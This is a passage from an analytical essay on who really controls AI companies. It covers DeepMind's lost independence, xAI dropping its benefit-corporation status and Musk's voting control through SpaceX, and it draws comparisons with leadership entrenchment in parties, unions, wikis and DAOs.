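A dispute in 2026 gave some indication of how much influence the staff still had. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the author's campaign, while a research scientist at DeepMind, to stop Google from selling its AI to the US military without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. About 250 employees signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, within a day or two. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Around the end of April, Google signed a deal that, in Turner's account, contained neither limit, although DeepMind had earlier pledged not to support autonomous weapons.

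Turner resigned over the deal, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. His account is still consistent with how his petition differed from the letter at OpenAI, in which staff threatened to leave. The petition asked a senior colleague for help, and Turner had thought from the start that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit.

### xAI's benefit status

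xAI began with a stronger legal commitment than DeepMind is known to have had. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, which is more than Delaware requires of a PBC.

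xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to records at the office of Nevada's secretary of state. The public learned of it from a CNBC report in August 2025, which MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised. In the meantime the press went on describing xAI as a company with a public mission. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed it beside Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The change therefore went largely unnoticed for about fifteen months. A missing annual report might have given it away, but apparently few people were looking for one.

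When xAI dropped the status, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over whether it had kept to its founding mission. One important difference is that OpenAI had accepted donations as a charity, while xAI had raised money from investors. Still, Musk was asking a court to hold a competitor to its public purpose while xAI was removing the legal basis for anyone to hold it to one.

### Who controls xAI now

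xAI acquired the social network X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing in June. SpaceX accounted for both deals as transactions between companies under common control.

SpaceX has two classes of ordinary shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors. SpaceX calculated that Musk would have about 82% of the votes after the listing, nearly all through Class B. According to The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*, he disclosed in August that he owned 48.4% of the company and had held more than 82% of the voting power since the listing.

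Musk is also chief executive and chairman. He can choose most of the directors with his Class B shares and the rest with his overall majority, so any director who wanted to dismiss him could stay on the board only as long as he allowed. The listing also made SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt controlled companies from requirements such as having a majority of independent directors. SpaceX told investors that it intended to rely on such exemptions.

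A merger between SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, could change the figures. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, reports that both boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore one. In late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimated that Musk could hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company if SpaceX's ten-vote shares carried over. He would then keep his majority at SpaceX and gain one at Tesla, where Parekh puts his share at 20%. The committees may get the other shareholders a better price, but they have no evident role in deciding how xAI develops its technology.

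### When a promise stops being convenient

An owner will usually keep a promise as long as breaking it would hurt the owner more than keeping it. If an outsider can enforce the promise, an owner that breaks it would probably lose in court. Otherwise the owner risks only bad publicity, the loss of some staff and its own discomfort. Secrecy can remove even these risks for a while, as it did for xAI.

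A promise about advanced AI also tends to become harder to keep as the technology becomes more valuable. In 2014 Google gave up little by agreeing that a panel would control a technology that did not exist. By 2023, after ChatGPT, AI was central to Google's business, and Google would have given up far more by making DeepMind independent. A commitment that its maker can revoke alone, and that no outsider can enforce, is therefore likely to fail once the technology is valuable, which is when the commitment matters most.

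Such promises have some value. Hodson found that Google had interfered little with DeepMind in the five years after the purchase, and a public promise gives employees and journalists something to cite when the company breaks it. But DeepMind's independence in those years depended on Google's willingness to leave it alone, and it is hard to know how much the agreement contributed to that willingness.

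### The owners' case

Google had reasonable grounds for refusing. It had paid about $600 million for DeepMind and covered its losses, and its directors would have answered to shareholders, regulators and courts for whatever DeepMind did. An Ethics Board that included all three founders was also an odd check, because they were supervising their own work. When Google took over DeepMind Health, DeepMind said everyone agreed it made sense to combine the work with more resources, and the same argument applies to the merger with Google Brain.

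A more general argument for putting one person or board in charge is that everyone then knows whom to blame. OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed that divided authority can work badly. Musk could add that dropping xAI's benefit status changed little, because it had given the public no right to sue and had left the directors wide discretion. He could also say, correctly, that investors can see from SpaceX's prospectus who is in charge. Formal authority and real control at SpaceX are in the same hands, and nobody who reads the prospectus could believe that the board restrains him.

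However, clear responsibility helps mainly after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody can act on it. Other shareholders cannot remove Musk. Courts and regulators can punish a company for breaking the law, but they generally cannot stop a decision that is reckless but legal. The argument justifies giving managers the power to run the company, but not leaving everyone else without the power to refuse, particularly when a mistake could harm people who own no shares.

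### The six questions for DeepMind and xAI

| | DeepMind's Ethics Board | Google's 2019 council | xAI's benefit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected the body? | Unclear. The founders reportedly sat on it, but Google executives were to fill most seats on the board reported in 2021. | Google invited all eight members. | xAI had no separate body. Its ordinary directors had the duty. |
| What did it know? | The founders knew DeepMind's work at first hand. | What Google chose to show it. | What the managers told the directors. The public was to get a yearly report. |
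| What could it do alone? | Reportedly control AGI technology, but only once DeepMind had built it. | Give advice. | Whatever the directors of any company can do. |
| What would using its power have cost? | Probably a conflict with the company that paid for the research. | Little, since members could only criticise. | Directors who defied Musk would have put their seats at risk. |
| Who could take the power away? | Google, unless the contract gave rights to people it could not replace. | Google, which did so after nine days. | The company itself, without a public announcement. |
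| Who outside would enforce it? | Nobody, as far as is known. | Nobody. | Probably only shareholders. |

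## Parties, unions and wikis: how leaders entrench themselves

Google could refuse DeepMind's requests because it owned the company, and Musk has enough votes to choose SpaceX's directors. Political parties and trade unions have no owner. Their members hold the formal authority and can elect and remove the leaders. Even so, a small leadership often gains lasting control of such organisations. Sociologists have studied this tendency, which can be called oligarchic drift, for more than a century under the name of oligarchy. Their work bears on AI companies because company directors, like union members, can have the right to dismiss people they depend on.

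### Michels's argument

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and protégé of Max Weber, belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In 1911 he published a book about how the party ran itself. The SPD, then the largest and richest socialist party in the world, promised to democratise the German state and claimed that it was already democratic internally. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* explains that Michels tried to show that the SPD was run no more democratically than the older conservative parties it criticised.

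Workers need an organisation because each of them is defenceless alone, Michels wrote in *Oligarchy*, an English selection from his book. But ten thousand people cannot meet regularly, hear one speaker or settle every dispute among themselves, so they hand the work to delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, the chief of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to win office, and he could not negotiate over wages without a written mandate that every member had signed. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that any of them could learn the bookkeeping and take over. Many early English unions appointed delegates by rotation or by lot.

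These controls lapse when the work becomes too hard for a member picked at random. Delegates have to negotiate, draft laws and speak in parliament, so the organisation begins to train them. In 1906 the SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 were experienced employees of the movement, 49 got posts as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Michels thought the school widened the gap between the leaders and everyone else, though nobody meant it to create a ruling group. Members who could no longer follow the details made do with summary reports and an occasional committee of inquiry.

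In Drochon's account, party leaders have three resources that members lack: knowledge that helps them win approval for their plans, control of the party's newspapers, and practice in speaking, writing and organising. Members' dues strengthen all three by paying for the leaders' salaries and for their travel to argue their case, while a critic with an ordinary job has to do the same in his spare time.

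Most members do not resist when leaders entrench themselves. Michels described the party as a pyramid with its voters at the base. Above them were the enrolled members, who numbered between a tenth and a thirtieth of the voters, then the smaller group who regularly came to meetings, then the officials and an executive committee of about half a dozen. He thought that members grumbled now and then but were delighted to find people who would look after their affairs. He attributed this partly to a German instinct for discipline. That explanation is dated, but low attendance was common well beyond Germany.

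In time the leaders come to regard their posts as their own property. In several parts of Germany, SPD leaders nominated one another in turn as delegates to party congresses, and ordinary members often failed to notice. Leaders also depend on the party for their living, so they put its survival ahead of its aims. Michels used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War, although their ideology required them to.

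The members could still dismiss a leader at any time, and Michels was most interested in why they seldom did. "The leader's principal source of power is found in his indispensability," he wrote. Nobody else knew the work, and a party that threw out a famous leader would look foolish across the country. Leaders could exploit this by threatening to resign. When a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, said he would leave unless the association protected him from such friction. The association expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian chamber of deputies resigned their seats because they disagreed with the party's rank and file about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. OpenAI's staff made a similar threat on Sam Altman's behalf in 2023.

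Real control moves to the leaders because they do the daily work, and this can happen without any change to the rules or to the members' formal authority.

### How strong is the tendency?

Michels called the result a law, and the English translation reads "who says organization, says oligarchy". Drochon notes that the German text has "tendency to oligarchy", and much of the book supports this milder wording. Michels conceded that members can replace their leaders, even though they cannot do without leaders altogether, and that the old leaders must keep in touch with the members because a rival might win them over. In the 1915 English edition, he wrote that oligarchy is held back by education that teaches members to criticise and by competition among parties that each depend on the competence of a few. He dropped both points from the 1925 German edition, by which time he was moving towards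 fascism.

Weber read an advance copy and sent Michels his objections in December 1910. He argued that domination runs in both directions. A shoemaker has power over Weber because he knows how to make boots, and Weber has power over the shoemaker because he pays for them. Members who vote, debate and pay dues likewise have some power over their officials. Weber also doubted that the interests of leaders and members necessarily conflicted. Michels thought the leaders had caused the SPD's drift from revolution to reform, but later scholars have argued that most members wanted higher living standards more than they wanted a revolution. If so, the party's moderation is poor evidence of oligarchy, because Dahl's test of power applies only when the two sides want different things.

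In *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005), the sociologist Darcy Leach defines an oligarchic organisation as one in which an entrenched minority holds power that the members consider illegitimate, and generally gets its way even against the majority's wishes. Having leaders, or even a few people with a great deal of power, is not enough to make an organisation oligarchic. The minority's power can come from formal office or informal influence, so a group that has abolished all its offices may still be an oligarchy. Long tenure is only a warning sign, since members may keep re-electing someone they like.

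*Union Democracy* (Strauss, 1991), a survey of research on American, British and Australian unions, compares several tests of whether a union is democratic. The easiest is to read the union's constitution, and most unions pass because they hold regular elections and let members stand. Another is to count how often incumbents lose, but leaders may run unopposed either because they are bullies or because they are good at the job. Strauss preferred to ask whether members can oppose their leaders without much difficulty or risk. Some unions with impeccable rules held their meetings at awkward times and places, and members who spoke up risked worse job assignments.

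Strauss's test is hard to apply because how hard it is to oppose a leader often depends on how people feel about the risk. It is still the best of these measures for judging oversight bodies, since silence does not count as consent under it. Several OpenAI directors lost their board seats in 2023 after voting to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

### The printers' union

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union (ITU), a union of North American printers in which two internal political parties competed for office year after year. Seymour Martin Lipset (1988) recalled first writing about it in 1943 for a course at Columbia University. He later studied it with two graduate students, Martin Trow and James Coleman, and their book, *Union Democracy*, appeared in 1956.

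The three first sampled print shops in New York and then questioned members within them, so they could compare men of similar background who worked in very different surroundings. They also questioned shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. The main sample had only 434 men, but the differences between shops were large and consistent. A printer's part in union politics depended a good deal on where he worked and with whom, as well as on his own opinions.

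The book's explanation for the union's democracy is long. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* sorts the conditions into six groups:

- the history and structure of the union and of the printing industry
- the status and culture of printers
- the motives that drew printers into union activity
- fair access to the means of political activity
- laws and values within the union and the trade
- whatever kept the two parties apart from each other

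Two parts of this explanation directly counter Michels's argument. Local unions that valued their autonomy had founded the ITU, so a critic of the national officers could build support in a local that those officers did not run. And each party readily exposed the other's misconduct, so members learned things that officeholders would rather have kept quiet. A standing opposition also weakens the claim that a leader is indispensable, since it can offer members a full set of experienced replacements. Lipset, Trow and Coleman largely accepted that organisations tend towards oligarchy, but thought the ITU's circumstances had held the tendency in check.

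The evidence comes from one union, and the book mostly compares two factors at a time, so it cannot show which conditions mattered most or whether a union that lacked some of them could copy the rest. The ITU also depended heavily on friendships among men who shared a trade, and Strauss points out that it failed another test of democracy, openness to women and minorities. Excluding them may have contributed to the closeness that made the union's politics so lively.

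Other unions were much more like the SPD. In most of the countries Strauss surveyed, a majority of union presidents won re-election until they retired. Many presidents stepped down in mid-term, which let the executive board appoint a successor who first faced the members as the incumbent. Strauss named incumbents who had lost, including in the unions of American mineworkers, musicians and screen actors, but he described such defeats as rare.

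### Locals that changed course

In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman (2000) asked how an organisation that has already drifted can recover. Scholars had long treated American unions as the standard illustration of Michels's law, because the unions had grown conservative in their aims and methods. Yet some local unions had recently turned to radical ones.

According to Voss, change in these locals required a crisis in the local, the rise of activists with experience outside it, and long-term support for change from the parent union. All three were necessary even where the new leaders had risen from within the local. Members who were unhappy with a comfortable leadership evidently could not change the local on their own.

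This finding is awkward for anyone who sees internal democracy as the cure, because part of the push came from national officers, whom Michels would have considered the greater oligarchs. Voss and Sherman were also studying what unions did, mainly whether they recruited new members and confronted employers, and a local can become more militant without giving its members any more say. Power passing to a few people and the organisation's goals changing to suit them, which researchers often treat as separate kinds of drift, may therefore need different remedies.

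### The United Auto Workers

In a more recent case, one faction, the Administration Caucus, controlled the United Auto Workers (UAW) for over seventy years, according to ZNetwork's *No Union Democracy, No Union Revitalization*. The UAW represents American car workers and a growing number of university staff. Members elected convention delegates, who elected the top officers. Most American unions chose their presidents this way when Strauss wrote. Some researchers he cites found closer contests where members voted directly, and suggested that delegates are easier for a union's administration to influence than ordinary members are. Others thought that conventions gave local unions more control.

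The caucus lost power through federal intervention rather than a members' rebellion at a convention. Federal prosecutors uncovered widespread corruption, two former presidents pleaded guilty to embezzlement, and in December 2020 the union settled a complaint by the US Department of Justice. The settlement, which a federal court approved the following month, put the union under an independent monitor for six years and required a referendum on how members should choose their top officers. In late 2021 about 64% of those who voted chose direct elections.

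The first direct election went to a run-off in March 2023. Shawn Fain, a critic of the caucus, beat the sitting president, Ray Curry, by 483 votes out of about 138,000. Fain then led a strike against all three Detroit carmakers that won much better contracts. Changing the voting system gave the opposition a chance, but with a few hundred more votes Curry would have stayed in office, and the same reforms might now look like a failure.

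Fain soon fell out with three officers elected on his slate: Margaret Mock, the secretary-treasurer, and the vice presidents Rich Boyer and Mike Booth. In June 2025 the monitor, Neil Barofsky, reported that Fain had taken departments away from Mock in retaliation after she refused to approve some spending. Fain's supporters accused the monitor of stirring up trouble. Mock, Boyer and Booth formed a rival slate for the 2026 election.

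Fain won reelection with 68% of the vote against five opponents, and Boyer came second with 14%, according to unofficial tallies in Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026). *UAW's Fain claims re-election with two-thirds of the vote* (Gruenberg, 2026) gives the same figure for Fain. The union's list of winners, which Mayhugh (2026) published in *Unofficial Results of the 2026 UAW International Officer Election*, contains 14 officers, and Fain's slate won every seat but one.

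The union's roughly 400,000 active members and 600,000 retirees can all vote for the top officers, but a little over 10% of them returned a ballot. About 7% of eligible voters chose Fain. At one large local at the University of California, 2,500 of 60,000 members voted. This is close to the pyramid Michels described, and direct elections did not change it, since turnout had been about the same in 2022.

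The vote still looks more like approval than capture. Labor Notes, a magazine sympathetic to the union's reformers, interviewed a dozen members, and most judged Fain by his contracts. Brooks (2026), in *Shawn Fain's Slate Has Swept the UAW Elections*, drew the same conclusion, though he used to be Fain's chief of staff. Stronger evidence is that three senior officers openly opposed Fain, and Boyer put his case to the members in the union's magazine, whereas Strauss had found that unions typically kept dissenting views out of their newspapers.

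Opposing Fain may become harder. His critics on the executive board have lost their seats, so the remaining checks on him are the one director from outside his slate, local unions that he does not control, and the monitor. Unless a court extends the settlement, the monitor will be gone by 2030, when members next elect their top officers.

### Wikis

The officials Michels studied drew salaries and spent the members' dues. Wikis can be used to test whether the drift toward oligarchy occurs without salaries or dues, because their contributors are volunteers. A wiki is a website that its readers can edit, and its administrators can also do things like block users and protect pages. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) studied 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a commercial host where anyone could open an account. Their data covered every edit from the company's founding in 2004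 to April 2010.

They tested three predictions: as a wiki gains contributors, it becomes less likely to appoint new administrators, its existing administrators do more of the administrative work, and administrators delete more of experienced editors' contributions. The first two concern the concentration of power. The third is meant to detect leaders whose interests have diverged from those of other committed members, since experienced editors' deleted edits are less likely to be vandalism.

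The data supported all three hypotheses. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors, the odds that a wiki added an administrator in a given week were 19% lower. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a wiki with ten times as many contributors would have odds about 38% lower. A 1% rise in the number of accounts went with 3% more administrative edits by administrators, holding total administrative edits constant, and 5% more deletions of experienced editors' work, holding the amount of such work constant. Shaw and Hill concluded that a small group present from the beginning tended to monopolise positions of authority.

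These are average results from one company's wikis, and some of the wikis looked much more democratic than others. Each measure also has an innocent explanation. A mature wiki may have all the administrators it needs. Administrators may do more because there is more work that only they can do, and experienced editors may make more edits that break the rules because a large site has many rules. The study did not ask contributors what they wanted, so by Leach's standard it is stronger evidence of entrenchment than of illegitimate rule. The pattern also may not extend to other online projects. Eight years later, *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) still treated it as an open question whether open-source software projects have conventional hierarchies or are a democratic exception.

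The finding still suggests that leaders can entrench themselves without some of the conditions that seemed essential in the SPD. Wiki administrators had no party school and no salary to protect, but arriving early and holding powers that newcomers lacked was apparently enough. Organisations that allocate votes in proportion to tokens, as many blockchain projects do, start with a source of concentrated power that the wikis did not have.

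### What slowed or reversed the drift

Opponents did best where they had a base that the leaders did not control. The ITU's critics had their own party and their own local unions, and Boyer and Mock held elected posts in the UAW from which Fain could not simply dismiss them. Strauss regards such independent centres of power as the main safeguard in national unions. He also notes that minority views are more likely to get a hearing when board members are elected by district, whereas a union-wide vote can give one faction every seat. In the UAW, though, a popular slate also won nearly every district.

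Outsiders did much to reverse oligarchy in the cases where it was reversed. A federal prosecutor and a court intervened in the UAW, and the parent union was partly responsible in the locals that Voss and Sherman studied. Strauss treats public intervention as a last resort, but it seems to have been the decisive step in the UAW, where members had elected convention delegates for seventy years without removing the caucus. A 1959 statute requires American unions to elect their officers by secret ballot, as OnLabor explains in *Democracy in the Union Movement*. It kept elections regular but did not make them competitive. Law may even help leaders entrench themselves. Dimick argues in *Revitalizing Union Democracy* that the triumph of oligarchy in American unions depends on the country's labour law and was never inevitable.

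New people also mattered, if they knew enough to run the organisation, and crises gave them an opening. It is unclear whether anyone could bring about these conditions on purpose, because a scandal or lost strike that discredits the old leaders also harms the members. The researchers who found these patterns also looked mostly at organisations where reform had succeeded. Some unions presumably had a crisis, determined activists and outside support but did not change.

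### From members to directors

A company's board is small enough to escape the first step of Michels's argument. Drochon cites an estimate that an organisation of rough equals can have at most about 1,000 members, and most boards have fewer than fifteen. Seven directors can all meet, read the same papers and question the chief executive in person. Each has a vote that might decide the matter, unlike a union member with one ballot among a million. It would therefore be a mistake to predict a board's decline from the SPD's size or from turnout in the UAW.

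Michels's later steps apply to a board almost unchanged. Managers know more than part-time directors, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, and they speak to staff, customers and investors, with whom directors usually have no direct channel. OpenAI's directors depended on Mira Murati to win over the staff in 2023, and Altman proved as hard to replace as Michels's party leaders. The employees' letter resembles the Ruhr miners' strike of 1905, which Michels used to show that the masses seldom act without their leaders. The strike looked spontaneous, but union officials had spent months threatening the mine owners with one and rousing the miners. Executives were likewise involved in the letter, although the staff had their own reasons to sign it.

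The comparison with members also fails because a board whose directors choose their own successors has no members to appeal to. When a union drifts, its members can still vote, and a challenger like Fain can use that. Such a board resembles a wiki run by its earliest administrators, and in Leach's terms the entrenched minority is there from the first day. Anthropic's trustees, who pick new trustees, are in this position by design. The founders of such a body presumably want it to be hard to replace, since a board that investors or staff could vote out would offer little protection against them. The danger is that the same design protects directors who have grown close to the managers, because nobody inside the company can remove them.

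Strauss describes this second danger in union officials, who come to live differently from the members, sympathise with employers and lose patience with troublemakers. A director of an AI company spends most board meetings with its executives, hears their account of its rivals, and may come to believe that the mission requires above all that the company survive and stay ahead. Michels's socialists similarly came to put their party's survival first. This can happen without corruption, and the directors would probably describe it as learning how the business works.

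The ITU's remedy of two standing parties would suit a board badly. Parties work because voters choose between them, and a board split into permanent camps would have nobody to settle the dispute. A board could get some of the same benefits in other ways. Different groups could appoint different directors, so that no single faction fills every seat, and the board could hire its own staff to check what the managers report. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Murati informed OpenAI's outside directors much as a rival party informed the printers, but neither had protection against Altman, and both soon gave way. Someone the chief executive could not dismiss might have held out longer.

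Strauss's test of whether members can oppose leaders at little personal risk also works for a body of seven. The talk of removing Helen Toner over a critical article suggests that dissent on OpenAI's board was risky even before Sam Altman's dismissal. For boards that appoint their own members, the most informative evidence is how they fill vacancies. If the board has ever chosen someone the managers opposed, and that person stayed, it has kept control of its own membership. If every new director has come from the chief executive's list, outsiders can learn about as little from the elections as from those in which SPD leaders took turns nominating one another.

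## DAOs: what voting records show about who decides

Companies seldom publish how each director voted, so outsiders have to judge a board by its vacancies, its resignations and the occasional court case. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) make much more of this evidence public. A DAO's members vote with tokens on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. Most of the large ones manage financial software, such as exchanges and lending markets for cryptocurrencies. Supporters describe DAOs as organisations with no central authority, in which token holders make the decisions.

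Token holders usually have the formal authority in a DAO. Researchers can check whether they also have real control, because voting records show both the votes members cast and the votes they could have cast.

### How a DAO takes a decision

In most DAOs one token carries one vote, and anyone can buy tokens on a market, much like shares. A proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches the quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a result to count. At Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, members first test a proposal in informal polls, and only someone with the backing of at least 1% of all tokens can then put it to a binding vote, according to *Who to regulate?* (Born, Gati and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by European Central Bank staff. GamesBeat reports that the proposal needs more votes for than against and at least 40 million yes-votes, or 4% of the billion tokens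 in existence.

Members who do not want to follow every proposal can assign their votes to a delegate, who votes on their behalf. They keep their tokens and can take the votes back at any time. In many DAOs, even holders who want to cast their own votes must first name themselves as delegate.

DAOs differ in how they carry out the result of a vote. In the most automatic ones, the proposal contains the code for the change, and a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) counts the votes and runs that code. Uniswap adds a two-day delay before a successful proposal takes effect, which gives people who object time to react. In other DAOs the vote is a poll on a website called Snapshot, and the result takes effect only if the people with access to the organisation's accounts act on it.

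Anyone can look up which addresses hold a DAO's tokens, whom they chose as delegates, how each address voted and often what happened next. A company's board leaves no comparable record, since its minutes are private and its members may settle their disagreements before they vote. DAO records also have gaps, since they contain addresses rather than names, and Born and colleagues note that some of the discussion takes place in private Signal or Telegram groups.

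### Three measures of voting power

Suppose a DAO has five members with 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and a decision requires more than half of the 100 votes. Researchers could describe how power is distributed among them in several ways.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It equals the sum of the differences in holdings between every pair of members, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n²m, where n is the number of members and m is their average holding. Here the ten differences add up to 150, so the Gini coefficient is 300 / (2 × 25 × 20) = 0.30.

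The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold a majority of the votes. In the example it is 2, because the largest member does not have a majority alone but the two largest together have 65 votes.

The Banzhaf index is a voter's share of all the cases in which one voter could change the result by switching sides. Calculating it for a group of five means listing, for each member, the 16 ways the other four could vote and counting those in which that member's vote decides the result.

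| Votes held | Splits (of 16) in which this member decides | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 50% |
| 25 | 4 | 16.7% |
| 15 | 4 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.3% |

The member with 25 votes has no more power than the member with 15. Either can form a majority with the largest member, and a majority without the largest member needs all four others. Anyone with more than half of the votes has an index of 1 and everyone else has 0, so Anthropic's founders' share has an index of 1 on matters where it carries 50.1% of the vote.

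These results assume that everyone votes. If only the first member and the last two vote, the first casts 40 of the 60 votes and decides alone. He no longer needs an ally, although he has gained no tokens.

The Gini coefficient is the least useful of the three for questions of control, because it depends heavily on how many tiny accounts exist. If 95 more people with almost no tokens joined the example, the coefficient would rise from 0.30 to about 0.97, but the same two members could still outvote everyone else. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports coefficients above 0.94 for five large DAOs and 0.99 for three of them. Those figures are probably so high in large part because thousands of addresses have hardly any votes.

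*The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) covers 21 DAOs on Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts most of the large ones. It would have taken 19 delegates to control the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives addresses readable names, but only one to control the lending platform Strike. Yet Strike had the lower Gini coefficient among delegates, 0.67 against 0.94 for ENS, which would normally indicate a more equal distribution. A single account had made every proposal in Strike's history and, after the first few, was the only account that voted. It voted with 131,000 tokens, just above the quorum of 130,000.

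The Banzhaf index comes closest to measuring real control, but it treats every split of the votes as equally likely, even though voters have allies and common interests. Most studies of DAOs use simpler counts.

### How few voters it takes

Feichtinger and colleagues found that fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the delegated votes in 17 of the 21 DAOs they studied. In 12 of them, three or fewer delegates held a majority. Their data ended in January 2023 and showed a slight trend towards wider distribution.

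More recent figures do not suggest that the trend went far. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined the 54 DAOs on the voting platform Tally that met its criteria. At the median, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes, close to the position of the largest member in the example above, and the ten largest held about 98%. In about two thirds of the 38 DAOs where delegates' votes could be compared with the quorum, one delegate could reach it alone.

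Madhwal and colleagues warn that this does not prove that anyone has captured these organisations. A delegate who can meet the quorum alone can still lose if enough others vote no. But a quorum that one person can meet does not serve its purpose, which is to stop a small group from deciding while everyone else is away.

Ziegler, Praski and colleagues (2024), in *A Network Analysis of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied many more organisations in less detail. They collected 31,002 DAOs from Snapshot and dropped test projects, DAOs with fewer than five proposals and proposals with fewer than five votes, which left about 47,000 proposals. For each proposal, they ranked the voters by voting power and counted how many, starting from the top, it took to pass 50% of the voting power cast. They called these the deciding voters. Their number, which is a Nakamoto coefficient for the votes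 actually cast, was below ten in 86.3% of the proposals.

This number is less striking than it looks because it automatically includes small polls. If a proposal has 17 voters or fewer, nine of them are always enough for a majority, even when everyone has the same number of votes. A better figure is the almost 3,500 proposals in which fewer than 1% of the voters were enough, which is possible only when more than 100 people voted. Deciding voters may also disagree with one another, so the count identifies voters who could have settled the result together, whether or not they did.

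Born and colleagues tried to identify who held power in four projects. These were the lending protocols Aave and MakerDAO, Uniswap, and Ampleforth, which issues a cryptocurrency. In both late 2022 and May 2023, the 100 largest addresses held more than 80% of each project's tokens. These figures overstate the concentration of votes because they include tokens in treasuries and on exchanges. At Uniswap, addresses linked to the project held 43%, but Born and colleagues could not tell how much belonged to the treasury and how much to founders or developers.

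The most active voters were mostly delegates, and the researchers could not identify 37% of them in the first period or 46% in the second. Uniswap's top voter was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to which 125 holders had delegated votes by May 2023. The public records therefore show that a few addresses dominate, but it is often hard to learn who they belong to. The members of a company's board are usually known, but it is harder to see which of them dominate.

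### Why the votes concentrate

This is partly because few people hold the tokens at first. When Uniswap created its tokens in 2020, it allotted 40% to its team, investors and advisers, kept 45% in a treasury and gave 15% to its users.

Most token holders do not vote, so participation in DAOs looks much like Michels's pyramid. Ziegler and colleagues found that about 5% of holders voted, and *New Online Communities* (2023) cites a study of 50 DAOs in which turnout was 1.77%. Turnout at the United Auto Workers was higher, at a little over 10% in 2026. A vote on Ethereum costs a fee that does not depend on how many tokens the voter has, so voting is cheap for a large holder but hardly worthwhile for a small one. At Uniswap, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, 88% of votes carried fewer than ten tokens, while a proposal needed 40 million.

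Some rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons make the concentration worse. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 active public DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for the size of their treasuries. They read the DAOs' governing programs and recorded who held the tokens on 1 September 2025.

In 36 of these DAOs, holders have to register before they can vote. Registration can keep out tokens that should not vote, such as those in the treasury or those that staff have not yet earned. But on average only 21% of eligible tokens were registered, and only four DAOs had more than half registered. Many of the rest were on exchanges such as Binance, which hold tokens for customers much as brokers hold shares for small investors, or in lending and trading programs that have no way to register. In 14 DAOs,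 these intermediaries held more tokens than all the registered voters combined.

Fifteen DAOs go further and make voters lock up their tokens for a time, which is called staking. This protects against people who buy tokens shortly before a vote, push through a harmful proposal and sell. Ten of 28 known attacks on DAOs used newly bought tokens, but Pahari and colleagues found that no DAO with staking had suffered such an attack. However, staking makes holders choose between voting and being able to sell, and the median DAO in this group had only about 27% of its tokens staked.

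Staking can also give control to a company that nobody elected, through financial choices that make sense for each holder. At Curve, an exchange, a holder who locks tokens for four years gets the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many holders want the profits without the wait, so they give their tokens to a service called Convex, which locks them, passes on the profits minus a fee, and keeps the votes. In return, holders get a substitute token that they can sell at any time. Convex had 53% of the voting power at Curve and 46% at Frax, and similar services had 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

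The effect of delegation is more mixed. Feichtinger and colleagues calculated that if every ENS holder voted directly, the 94 largest would be needed for a majority, compared with 19 delegates. At Uniswap the numbers were 30 and 11, and at Compound, a lending market, 25 and 6. The comparison somewhat overstates how much delegation concentrates power, because most of those holders would not vote directly. Pahari and colleagues found a smaller effect in their newer data. In a fifth of their DAOs, the combined share of the ten largest delegates was more than five percentage points above that of the ten largest direct voters, but in about 40% of those that allowed delegation there was hardly any difference.

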